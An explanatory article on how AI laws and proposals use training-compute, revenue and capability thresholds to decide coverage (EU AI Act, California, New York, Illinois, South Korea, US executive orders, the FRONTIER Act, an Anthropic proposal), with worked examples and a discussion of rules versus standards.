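# Quantitative thresholds in AI regulation: how cut-offs decide who is covered, and how they relate to risk

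## What is a regulatory threshold?

A regulatory threshold is a rule that imposes different legal duties depending on whether a measured quantity is above or below a fixed number. Labour, banking, environmental and product safety law all contain such rules. For example, a business with enough revenue must pay the minimum wage, and a bank with enough assets must meet stricter capital standards. Since 2023, governments have also written thresholds for artificial intelligence (AI). The European Union's AI Act, for instance, places extra duties on providers of models that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train.

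Most AI thresholds concern foundation models, which are general-purpose models that take large amounts of data and computation to build and can be used in many different applications. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their time. Developers train a model by running a program that uses the data to adjust the model's internal numbers through many additions and multiplications. Each of these arithmetic steps is a floating-point operation (FLOP), and the total number of them is the model's training compute. Training compute measures how much calculation was done, not how fast. It is usually written as a power of ten, such as 10^25, which is a one followed by 25 zeros.

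*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written to advise the state's governor, defines a threshold in general terms as "a simple decision rule". The rule compares a quantity, such as training compute, with a value, such as 10^26 FLOP, and entities that exceed the value come under more regulatory scrutiny than those that do not. In everyday speech, "threshold" often means the number alone. A separate word, "cut-off", is better for the number, because legislators can change it without changing the rest of the rule.

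### Why laws have a scope

An AI law with no threshold would put the same duties on everyone who trains a model, from a doctoral student to a company spending billions. No single set of duties would be strict enough for the company and still manageable for the student. Thresholds apply the principle of proportionality, which holds that duties should match the risk an activity carries and that the organisation that owes them should have the means to comply. Bommasani and colleagues start from this principle, and note that the United States and 29 other governments endorsed a "proportionate governance and regulatory approach" in the Bletchley Declaration at the UK's 2023 AI safety summit. A cut-off spares small organisations the cost of compliance and lets a regulator concentrate on the few organisations that most need watching.

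Risk has two components, how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 injuries and a one-in-ten chance of 100 injuries both come to ten expected injuries, though a regulator may well fear the first more. Nobody can measure either component for a model that a company has yet to train, and for many harms nobody can measure them with much confidence even in a finished model. Lawmakers therefore tend to use a proxy, a quantity they can measure in place of risk. Training compute is the usual proxy in AI law. According to Bommasani and colleagues, policymakers have used it as a proxy for some mixture of greater capability, greater danger of misuse and greater harm once a model is in use. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes this way of sorting models as "simple and clean, albeit imprecise".

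### The parts of the rule

A threshold has four parts: the quantity, the cut-off, the unit that the rule sorts, and the duties that change at the cut-off. Six examples that Bommasani and colleagues take from other fields are divided into these parts below.

| Law | Measured quantity | Cut-off | Unit | What changes past the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Fair Labor Standards Act | Annual revenue | $500,000 | Business | Recordkeeping duties begin |
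| US Dodd-Frank Act | Total consolidated assets | $250 billion | Bank | The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises more strictly |
| EU Digital Services Act | Monthly active users in the EU | 45 million | Online platform or search engine | The strictest tier of duties begins |
| US Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act | Lead content | 100 parts per million | Accessible part of a children's product | The product becomes illegal |
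| US Clean Air Act | Tons of pollutant per year | 100 or 250, by type of source | Facility | The facility needs a permit |
| US workplace injury reporting standard | Employees | 10 | Business | The business must keep full injury logs |

The measured quantity depends on rules about what to count. The $500,000 test excludes retail excise taxes that the seller states separately, according to the statutory wording in USLegal's *Enterprise Engaged in Commerce Law and Legal Definition*. The Clean Air Act test counts a facility's potential emissions as well as its actual ones.

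Only some cut-offs have a visible rationale. The figure of 45 million users is a tenth of the EU's population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must adjust it when the population moves at least 5% from its 2020 level (European Commission, 2025, *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*). By October 2025 the population had grown by 2.7 million, far short of the roughly 22 million that would require a change. The bank cut-off, by contrast, is a round number of dollars, which was $50 billion until Congress raised it in 2018 (Labonte, 2023, *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks*).

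The choice of what a threshold classifies can matter as much as the number. The Digital Services Act classifies services rather than companies, so a firm with fewer than 50 employees falls into the top tier if its platform has 45 million users. The Clean Air Act applies its thresholds to individual plants, whatever the size of their owners. An AI rule could classify models or the companies that develop them, and the two choices would cover different organisations. Bommasani and colleagues warn that generic company-level measures such as head count can miss small developers of powerful models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, and cover large firms in other industries that are only trying AI out. A rule could also classify uses, so that an employer screening job applicants with a model would have duties that a novelist drafting dialogue with the same model would not.

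Falling below a threshold seldom removes every duty. The Digital Services Act has basic obligations for every intermediary service, further ones for hosting services, more for online platforms, and a final layer for very large ones. According to the European Commission's *DSA* page, the final layer requires a platform, among other things, to assess and reduce the systemic risks linked to its service, undergo an independent audit at least once a year, and give vetted researchers access to data. A platform has four months to comply after the Commission designates it as very large, and it loses that status only after a full year below 45 million users.

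### The rule as a function

In its simplest form a threshold is a function of one number. Let x be the measured quantity and c the cut-off:

```
covered(x) = yes   if x > c
             no    if x ≤ c
```

The output is either yes or no. If the cut-off c is 10^25 FLOP, a model trained with 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP gets the same answer as one trained with a hundred times as much, and a model trained with 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP gets the opposite answer. Some laws use "greater than" and others "equal to or greater than". The difference hardly ever matters for quantities as large as training compute, but it does for small counts. For example, the injury reporting standard partially exempts businesses with at most ten employees, so the full duty begins with the eleventh.

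Few real laws stop at one comparison. They join several conditions with AND, which narrows the scope, or with OR, which widens it. The $500,000 test is a good example, because the short version of it misleads. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #14* (2009) sets out two routes by which the Fair Labor Standards Act protects a worker:

```
enterprise covered = (at least 2 employees)
                     AND (annual sales ≥ $500,000
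                          OR hospital, care provider, school
                          or government agency)

worker covered     = (works for a covered enterprise)
                     OR (regularly works in interstate commerce)
```

A small private school with sales of $100,000 is therefore covered. So is a secretary who regularly types letters that go to other states, even if her firm has sales of only $200,000. A business with sales below the threshold falls outside one branch of the rule, but the other branches can still apply.

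Under Article 33 of the Digital Services Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the top tier applies only to services that have at least 45 million users and that the European Commission has designated. A service that reaches 45 million users is therefore not in that tier until the Commission designates it. By November 2025 the Commission had designated 23 platforms and two search engines and had withdrawn one designation. Designation need not be slow. The Commission designated the marketplace Temu about a year after it started operating in the EU in April 2023.

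US banking law combines conditions with both AND and OR. According to Labonte, the full set of stricter standards applies to a domestic bank if it has a holding company (a parent company that owns one or more banks) AND meets any one of three conditions: it has more than $250 billion in assets, OR it has $75 billion in cross-border activity, OR it is one of the eight US banks that regulators class as systemically important worldwide. Signature Bank and First Republic each had more than $100 billion in assets when they failed in 2023, but the stricter standards did not apply to them because neither had a holding company.

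### Covering, looking closer and forbidding

Lawmakers use numbers for three different purposes, and much confusion about AI thresholds comes from running them together.

A scoping threshold determines who owes a set of duties, not whether the thing being regulated is acceptable. A platform does nothing wrong by gaining its 45-millionth user, but it is then large enough that its failures could affect a great many people, so it has to examine those possible failures.

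A threshold can also identify which companies a regulator should examine more closely. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, the Federal Reserve must set stricter standards for bank holding companies with at least $250 billion in assets. It may apply any of those standards to a particular company with at least $100 billion, but only if it determines that doing so would protect financial stability or the company's own soundness. In deciding, it must consider the company's capital structure, complexity, activities and other risk factors. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training compute, if lawmakers use it at all, may work best in a similar way, as an initial filter that takes little effort to apply and identifies developers who may warrant greater scrutiny. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) likewise treats compute as an initial filter that narrows the scope of regulation.

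The lead rule, by contrast, bans products that exceed its threshold. According to CPSC, the US consumer product safety regulator, a children's product with more than 100 parts per million of lead in an accessible component is a "banned hazardous substance". Lead limits also depend on considerations other than safety. Metal bicycle parts, for example, may contain 300 parts per million. Congress also took account of what manufacturers could achieve. The statute, published on the US government site govinfo, lowered the general limit from 300 to 100 in stages, with an exception wherever the regulator found 100 technologically unfeasible.

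How closely a measure must track risk depends on which of these purposes it serves. A filter that catches a harmless bank takes up some of the regulator's and the bank's time, whereas a limit that catches a harmless toy takes the toy off the market. A ban can be based on lead content because lead is itself the hazard. Training compute harms nobody directly, so a ban based on it would need a much stronger link between compute and danger than a reporting duty does.

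In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) sort AI thresholds by metric (risk, model capabilities or training compute) and by function. They reserve "risk threshold" for a limit that lawmakers or companies state in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm. The boundaries between the AI Act's risk categories do not meet this definition, although other scholars have called them risk thresholds. A capability threshold refers to what a model can do. The AI company Anthropic, for example, has tied specific safety measures to specific capabilities in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The AI Act's 10^25 FLOP figure is a training compute threshold. Companies may exceed it by any amount, but they take on more duties when they do.

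### Final classifications and presumptions

A law can treat its cut-off as final, or it can let those above it argue that they should be exempt. The $500,000 test allows no such argument. A business with $600,000 in sales can dispute the bookkeeping, but it can't avoid coverage by proving that it treats its workers well. The 45 million test works in much the same way. A company can contest the count, or whether its service is a platform at all, but Article 33 has no separate exemption for a platform that proves itself harmless. The retailer Zalando, which shows its own goods alongside those of other sellers, asked the EU's General Court to annul its designation. The European Commission reports that the court upheld the designation in September 2025.

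The AI Act instead uses training compute as evidence of a model's capabilities. A model belongs in the Act's strictest class, general-purpose models "with systemic risk", if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities, could spread widely, and significantly affects the EU market through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP.

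A presumption of this kind is rebuttable, meaning that it holds unless someone shows otherwise. Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. This early deadline is realistic because developers allocate computing resources well before training begins, as explained in *Recital 112*, part of the Act's explanatory text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. With the notification, the provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the classification stands.

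These designs differ in who has to make the case. At $250 billion in assets, a bank holding company comes under stricter standards automatically. At $100 billion, the Federal Reserve has to justify applying them. At 10^25 FLOP, the company has to justify an exemption, and any doubt counts against it. A model trained with less compute is not presumed safe. The Commission can still designate it using other criteria, such as the number of users or results on capability tests, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The provider can then ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

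## Which thresholds do AI laws and bills use?

As of December 2026, AI laws mainly use two training compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP, while California, New York, Illinois and South Korea use 10^26. The American state laws also use the developer's revenue to determine how many duties it has. A US executive order of June 2026 instead covers models based on their cyber capabilities, which government agencies measure through a classified process.

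### The European Union

The AI Act has two tiers of duties for companies that provide general-purpose models. The company's size does not affect which tier applies.

The lower tier covers every general-purpose model. The Act defines these by the range of tasks they can perform, which is hard to judge in marginal cases, so the European Commission added a training-compute figure in its July 2025 guidelines. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the guidelines cover models that took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified at least 201 models above that figure and another 126 that might be above it. The figure is only a guide, and a model that exceeds it but performs one narrow task, such as transcribing speech, is not general-purpose.

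The upper tier covers models with systemic risk. Together the tiers look like this:

```
lower tier = general-purpose model
             (as a guide: compute > 10^23
              AND generates language, or images or video from text)

upper tier = general-purpose model
             AND (high-impact capabilities,
                     presumed if compute > 10^25
                  OR designation by the Commission)
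```

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the latest amendments marked, lists the duties of each tier. In the lower tier, a provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. In the upper tier, it must also evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). It must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

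Open-source developers take on six new duties when their model crosses the 10^25 cut-off, while other developers take on four. The difference arises because the Act exempts open-source developers from the two documentation duties if they release the model under a free licence and publish its parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. That exemption ends when the model enters the upper tier.

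When the Commission designates a model as having systemic risk, it must take into account the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- results on capability tests, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
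- reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end-users

Only one of these criteria has a number attached. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the market because of its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This presumption is narrower than the one at 10^25 because it settles only one of the seven criteria, and the model stays in the lower tier unless the Commission designates it. The annex gives no weights for combining the criteria.

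A provider that wants to rebut the 10^25 presumption has to argue from the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). When the Commission designates a model, it can also consider how many people and businesses use it.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use in recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. It also did not change the 10^25 figure, although Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported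 in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update.

Enforcement began a year later, on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California, New York and Illinois

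California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since adopted its threshold, which has two steps:

```
frontier developer       = trained, or began training, a foundation model
                           AND compute > 10^26

large frontier developer = frontier developer
                           AND gross revenue > $500 million
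                               in the preceding calendar year
```

Each term in these formulas excludes some developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers only foundation models, so a weather forecasting model would not qualify, however much compute its training used. The compute total includes the original training run, fine-tuning and any other later training. Revenue means the gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates, whether or not it comes from AI. A small laboratory owned by a large retailer can therefore count as large, while an independent laboratory with little revenue does not, even if it has raised billions from investors.

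All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. The report covers details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, and the New York and Illinois texts give them 72 hours to do so. They must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which the statutes define by the number of casualties and the amount of property damage.

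A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Its transparency reports must summarise the results of its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. In New York and Illinois, it must also send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models, by default every three months.

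The framework must include thresholds that the developer sets. The New York act, for example, requires the developer to define and assess thresholds for identifying whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The state's cut-offs for compute and revenue determine which developers must do this.

The revenue cut-off also affects penalties. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only from large frontier developers. The Illinois text has the same limits and restriction. A company with $400 million in revenue and a model above 10^26 FLOP must provide transparency and incident reports in both states, but neither act sets a civil penalty for failing to do so.

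#### How New York came to use revenue

New York's legislature first passed a bill with a different threshold. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), a frontier model under that version generally had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost. The duties applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models, regardless of revenue. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), the final version adopted California's definition of a covered model and replaced much of the rest with text similar to California's.

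This change gave some developers more duties and others fewer. A company that spends $200 million on training a model but earns $50 million a year would have owed every duty under the first version, and now owes only the basic ones. A company that earns billions but trains a 10^26 FLOP model for less than $100 million would have owed nothing under the first version, and now owes the full set. The second case becomes more likely over time because computation tends to get cheaper.

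The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a delay that gives developers more time to prepare, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York also departs from the shared template. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts and pay a share of the regulator's costs. This is a registration requirement, not a licence, because the regulator does not approve individual models. The act exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state.

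#### What Illinois added

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that Illinois is the third state with such a law and the first to require annual independent audits. Under the engrossed text of the bill (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), a large frontier developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company, give the auditor unredacted documents and publish a summary of the findings. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large if that is later.

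Large frontier developers must register with Illinois from January 2027 and renew the registration every year. The duty to publish a framework begins in January 2028, a date that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also gives. A company above both cut-offs in December 2026 therefore has more than a year before it must publish a framework in Illinois, although California already requires one.

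Levi and colleagues call the state laws an emerging patchwork, while *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) presents them as steps towards a national standard led by the states. Both are partly right. The three states use the same two cut-offs, so a developer needs to work out its status only once, but it then has to follow three sets of deadlines, filings and audit rules.

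Few developers are in this position so far. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The laws also apply to developers based elsewhere if people in the three states can use their models.

Another Illinois General Assembly bill defines a frontier model as one that either exceeds 10^26 operations or costs more than $100 million in compute, whereas New York's first version required a model to meet both of two similar tests. An expensive model below 10^26 operations would therefore qualify under the Illinois bill. Developers could also benefit from qualifying, because those that published a safety protocol and met other conditions would be protected from liability for harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly.

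### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. When an AI system's training compute reaches a level set by presidential decree, the Act requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The decree set the level at 10^26 FLOP and added conditions about how advanced and how risky the system is. The duties apply only if a system meets these conditions as well as the compute threshold. The test does not include revenue.

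### US federal policy

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, introduced the 10^26 figure into American policy. It required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. The order set a lower cut-off, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

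California's SB 1047 added a cost test to the same figure. It would have covered only models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to adopt safety protocols and be able to shut a model down fully. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as those it covered. SB 53 later kept the compute cut-off, dropped the cost test and imposed lighter duties.

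President Trump's own order on frontier models, which he signed on 2 June 2026, takes a different approach. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains that three agencies had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The agencies were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (the US signals intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They were also to set the level of capability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model":

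```
covered frontier model = cyber capability, by classified benchmarking,
                         reaches the level the agencies set
```

In this respect, the order uses a capability threshold, whereas the earlier order used a compute threshold. Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses* likewise describes the designation as depending on advanced cyber capabilities. A developer can calculate its training compute before training begins, but cannot tell from public information whether its model will fall under this order.

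The order attaches no mandatory duties to the designation. It directs the agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers and disclaims any authority to create a mandatory licence for new models. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

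The Center, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks after that, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. In July, the news outlet Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. These events are good evidence that the government influenced when companies released models, but weaker evidence about the threshold itself, because the export controls were a separate measure and nobody outside the process can check whether either company's models had crossed the agencies' cut-off.

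### Proposals for new thresholds

#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House of Representatives in the summer of 2026. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the states' compute cut-off but replaces their revenue test with two higher tiers that depend on both revenue and spending:

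```
frontier developer   = compute > 10^26

large developer      = frontier developer
                       AND revenue > $50 million
                       AND AI development spending ≥ $1 billion

very large developer = frontier developer
                       AND revenue > $5 billion
                       AND AI development spending ≥ $10 billion
```

Revenue and spending are totals for the developer and its affiliates over the preceding 36 months, recalculated on the first day of each month. Spending of $1 billion over 36 months averages about $333 million a year, and revenue of $50 million averages less than $17 million, so both amounts are smaller than they look beside the states' annual figure. Spending includes development, training, security and evaluation, whether or not the company records it as an immediate expense.

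The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes duties that increase with each tier. All frontier developers would have to publish transparency reports and report safety incidents. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework, undergo an annual audit of their compliance with it and register with the Commerce Department. Very large developers would also need a licensed independent organisation to assess continually whether they reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

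An auditor of a large developer checks whether the company followed its own framework. In the bill's extra tier, which covers companies that have spent at least $10 billion over three years, the independent organisation would also judge whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough.

Under one of the bill's strongest powers, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict any frontier developer's model, regardless of the developer's revenue, after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A start-up with no revenue would be exempt from the audit but could still face such an order.

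The bill would also prevent states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of this clause's targets. If the federal tiers replaced the state ones, some companies would drop to a lower tier. For example, a company with $600 million in annual revenue and $500 million in AI spending over three years is large under the state laws but would be an ordinary frontier developer under the bill.

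#### Anthropic's framework

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) recommends a lower compute cut-off than any American law uses and combines it with a choice of two financial tests:

```
covered developer = compute > 10^25
                    AND (annual AI revenue > $500 million
                         OR annual AI research spending > $1 billion)
```

Both dollar figures are annual, and the $500 million would rise with inflation. Unlike the state laws, the proposal counts only revenue from AI, so shop sales would not make a retailer with a small AI laboratory a covered developer. Because a developer needs to meet only one of the two dollar figures, a laboratory that spends $2 billion a year on research and sells nothing would be covered. It would stay below the FRONTIER Act's large tier because it lacks $50 million in revenue.

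Covered developers would have to publish a safety framework and a report on their overall risks at least every six months, and document important new models when they release them. They would also have to engage an independent evaluator, maintain a security programme and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The proposal has no lighter tier, so a developer would have all of these duties or none.

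Anthropic bases the cut-offs on its current understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model requires. It accepts that a capability threshold may make sense later if that amount falls. The proposal would cover Anthropic itself as well as its largest competitors, though the company still has a commercial interest in what the rules require.

### One company under every rule

Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose language model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and earns $2 billion a year from AI. It offers the model in the EU, the United States and South Korea. The table applies each rule to this company, including the two that never became law or are no longer law.

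| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Cut-offs | Main duties | Does it cover the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, lower tier | In force | General-purpose model; 10^23 FLOP as a guide | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | Yes |
| EU AI Act, upper tier | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Above 10^25 FLOP (rebuttable), OR designation | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Yes, by presumption |
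| California SB 53 | In force | Above 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million revenue | Transparency and incident reports; safety framework for large developers | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Similar to California, plus registration of large developers | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; main duties start in 2027 and 2028 | Same as California | Similar to New York, plus annual audits of large developers | No |
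| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force | 10^26 FLOP, AND further conditions | Risk management and incident response | No |
| US executive order of June 2026 | In force; framework unpublished | Level of cyber capability | None mandatory | Unknown |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Above 10^26 FLOP; two higher tiers by revenue AND spending | Transparency and incident reports, then audits, then independent assessment | No |
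| Anthropic's framework | Company proposal | Above 10^25 FLOP, AND ($500 million AI revenue OR $1 billion AI research spending a year) | Safety framework, risk reports, outside evaluation, security | Yes |
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Above 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological data | Reports to the government | No |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Above 10^26 operations AND $100 million training cost | Safety protocols, shutdown capability | No |

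The EU covers the company because its compute is four times the 10^25 cut-off. The company must meet the duties of both tiers unless it rebuts the presumption. Revenue doesn't affect this classification, but it does affect the possible fine. If the $2 billion is the company's entire worldwide turnover, a fine of 3% would be $60 million.

In the three American states, the company is not a frontier developer because its model used too little compute. The model would have needed more than 2.5 times as much. The company earns four times the $500 million cut-off for large frontier developers, but that category includes only companies that already qualify as frontier developers. It therefore does not have to produce even the basic transparency report. The FRONTIER Act and South Korea's law also exclude the company because of its compute, so its spending and the risk of its system do not affect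 whether they cover it.

The company falls under Anthropic's proposal because it satisfies both parts of the rule: 4 × 10^25 exceeds 10^25, and $2 billion in AI revenue exceeds $500 million. Its research spending does not matter, since either financial test is enough. The June 2026 executive order is the only rule whose coverage these facts are not enough to determine. It depends on how capable the model is at finding software vulnerabilities, and only the agencies' classified benchmarking can establish whether the model meets their cut-off.

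Suppose the company then trains a successor model with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The company's position in the EU stays the same, but in the three states it goes from having no duties to having all the duties of a large developer, skipping the basic tier. Under the FRONTIER Act, its status would depend on three years of accounts. Steady revenue of $2 billion a year adds up to $6 billion, above the $5 billion cut-off for a very large developer. The company would enter that tier only if it had also spent at least $10 billion on AI development. If it had spent between $1 billion and $10 billion, it would enter the large tier.

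The EU would still presume systemic risk if the same successor model belonged to a start-up with $10 million in revenue and $1.5 billion a year in AI research spending. The three states and the FRONTIER Act would treat the start-up as a frontier developer with only the basic duties, because each sets a minimum revenue for further duties. Under Anthropic's proposal, the start-up would owe every duty because its research spending alone satisfies the financial test.

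## Why draw a sharp line when risk varies by degree?

A threshold sorts models into two groups, but most risks vary continuously, according to Bommasani and colleagues. They count this mismatch among the general defects of thresholds.

Let x be a model's training compute and R(x) its expected harm. If R rises smoothly, a small change in x changes R only slightly. The legal duties D(x) jump when x passes the cut-off c and are constant on either side of it. In the invented example below, expected harm doubles each time compute grows tenfold, and the units are scaled so that a model with an expected harm of 20 warrants 20 units of duties.

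```
R(x) = 10 × 2^k     where k = log10(x / 10^25)

D(x) = 0            if x ≤ 10^25
       20           if x > 10^25
```

| Training compute (FLOP) | Expected harm, R | Duties, D | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 5 | 0 | 5 too few |
| 0.99 × 10^25 | 9.97 | 0 | 9.97 too few |
| 1.01 × 10^25 | 10.03 | 20 | 9.97 too many |
| 10^26 | 20 | 20 | None |
| 10^27 | 40 | 20 | 20 too few |

On a graph, R is a steadily climbing curve, D is a single step, and the vertical distance between them is the mismatch. The two models on either side of the line differ by less than 1% in expected harm, yet only one of them has any duties. The models at 1.01 × 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP have identical duties, although the larger is about four times as dangerous. The largest mismatch in this example is far above the line, even though complaints about thresholds usually concern the unequal treatment of similar models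 close to it.

The legal scholar Adam Kolber introduced the terms "smooth" and "bumpy" for laws in *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014) and applied them to punishment in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (2016). Under a smooth law, a small change in the facts of a case changes the legal outcome slightly, like turning a dimmer, while under a bumpy law it can have no effect or a large one, like moving an ordinary light switch. Some American states lengthen the sentence for selling drugs within 1,000 feet of a school. Sellers at 100 feet and 900 feet get the same increase, which can be ten years in Arkansas, and a seller at 1,001 feet gets none. Kolber uses the term "rounding error" for the gap between the outcome someone deserves and the nearest one the law offers.

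### The case for a fixed number

Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 60 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unsafe speed is a standard. The rule penalises someone who drives at 65 on a clear, empty road and permits 59 on ice. The standard avoids both errors in principle, but drivers have to guess what a police officer or court will consider unsafe.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analyses the choice in terms of cost and timing. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, whereas a court or agency settles the content of a standard afterwards. Rules usually cost more to write. Standards usually cost more to use, because people must work out what the standard requires of them and an adjudicator must then work it out again. In symbols, let F be the cost of writing the law, a the cost of applying it once and n the number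 of times someone applies it:

```
cost of a rule     = F_rule + n × a_rule
cost of a standard = F_standard + n × a_standard

the rule is cheaper if
n > (F_rule − F_standard) / (a_standard − a_rule)
```

If a rule cost $10 million more to write and saved $200,000 per decision, it would recover the extra cost after 50 decisions. For AI, the number of decisions depends on whom one counts. So few models exceed 10^26 FLOP that a regulator could study each one individually. But everyone who trains a smaller model also needs to know whether the law applies, and few tests would tell them as easily as a numerical threshold. A university group planning a run of 10^22 FLOP can see from a rough estimate that it is far below the threshold. The rule loses some of its advantage if lawmakers have to rewrite it every few years, because they pay the cost of writing it each time.

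Kaplow adds that people are more likely to behave as the law intends if they can find out what it requires without much effort or expense. This is especially important for AI because of timing. A developer knows its approximate training compute while it is still budgeting for security and testing. If a regulator decided only after release that the model had needed protection against theft during training, the decision would come too late for the developer to provide it.

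A numerical threshold also limits favouritism. Two companies that use the same training compute are treated the same, however well connected they are, and officials have less to negotiate over. Kolber accepts a version of this argument for criminal law, where fixed penalties may reduce the effect of judges' racial and other biases. But two models trained with the same amount of compute may carry very different risks.

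### A number does not require a jump

These advantages come from having a clear number, and a law can have one without a large jump in duties. Kolber illustrates the difference with two speeding laws. One imposes a flat fine of $100, and the other charges $10 for each mile per hour above the limit. Both are rules, and drivers can understand either one, but only the flat fine jumps. Standards can be bumpy or smooth too, so there are four combinations:

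| | Duties jump at a line | Duties grow by degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Full testing programme for any model above 10^25 FLOP | One day of testing for every 10^24 FLOP |
| Standard | Full testing programme for any model that poses a serious risk | Testing in proportion to the risk a model poses |

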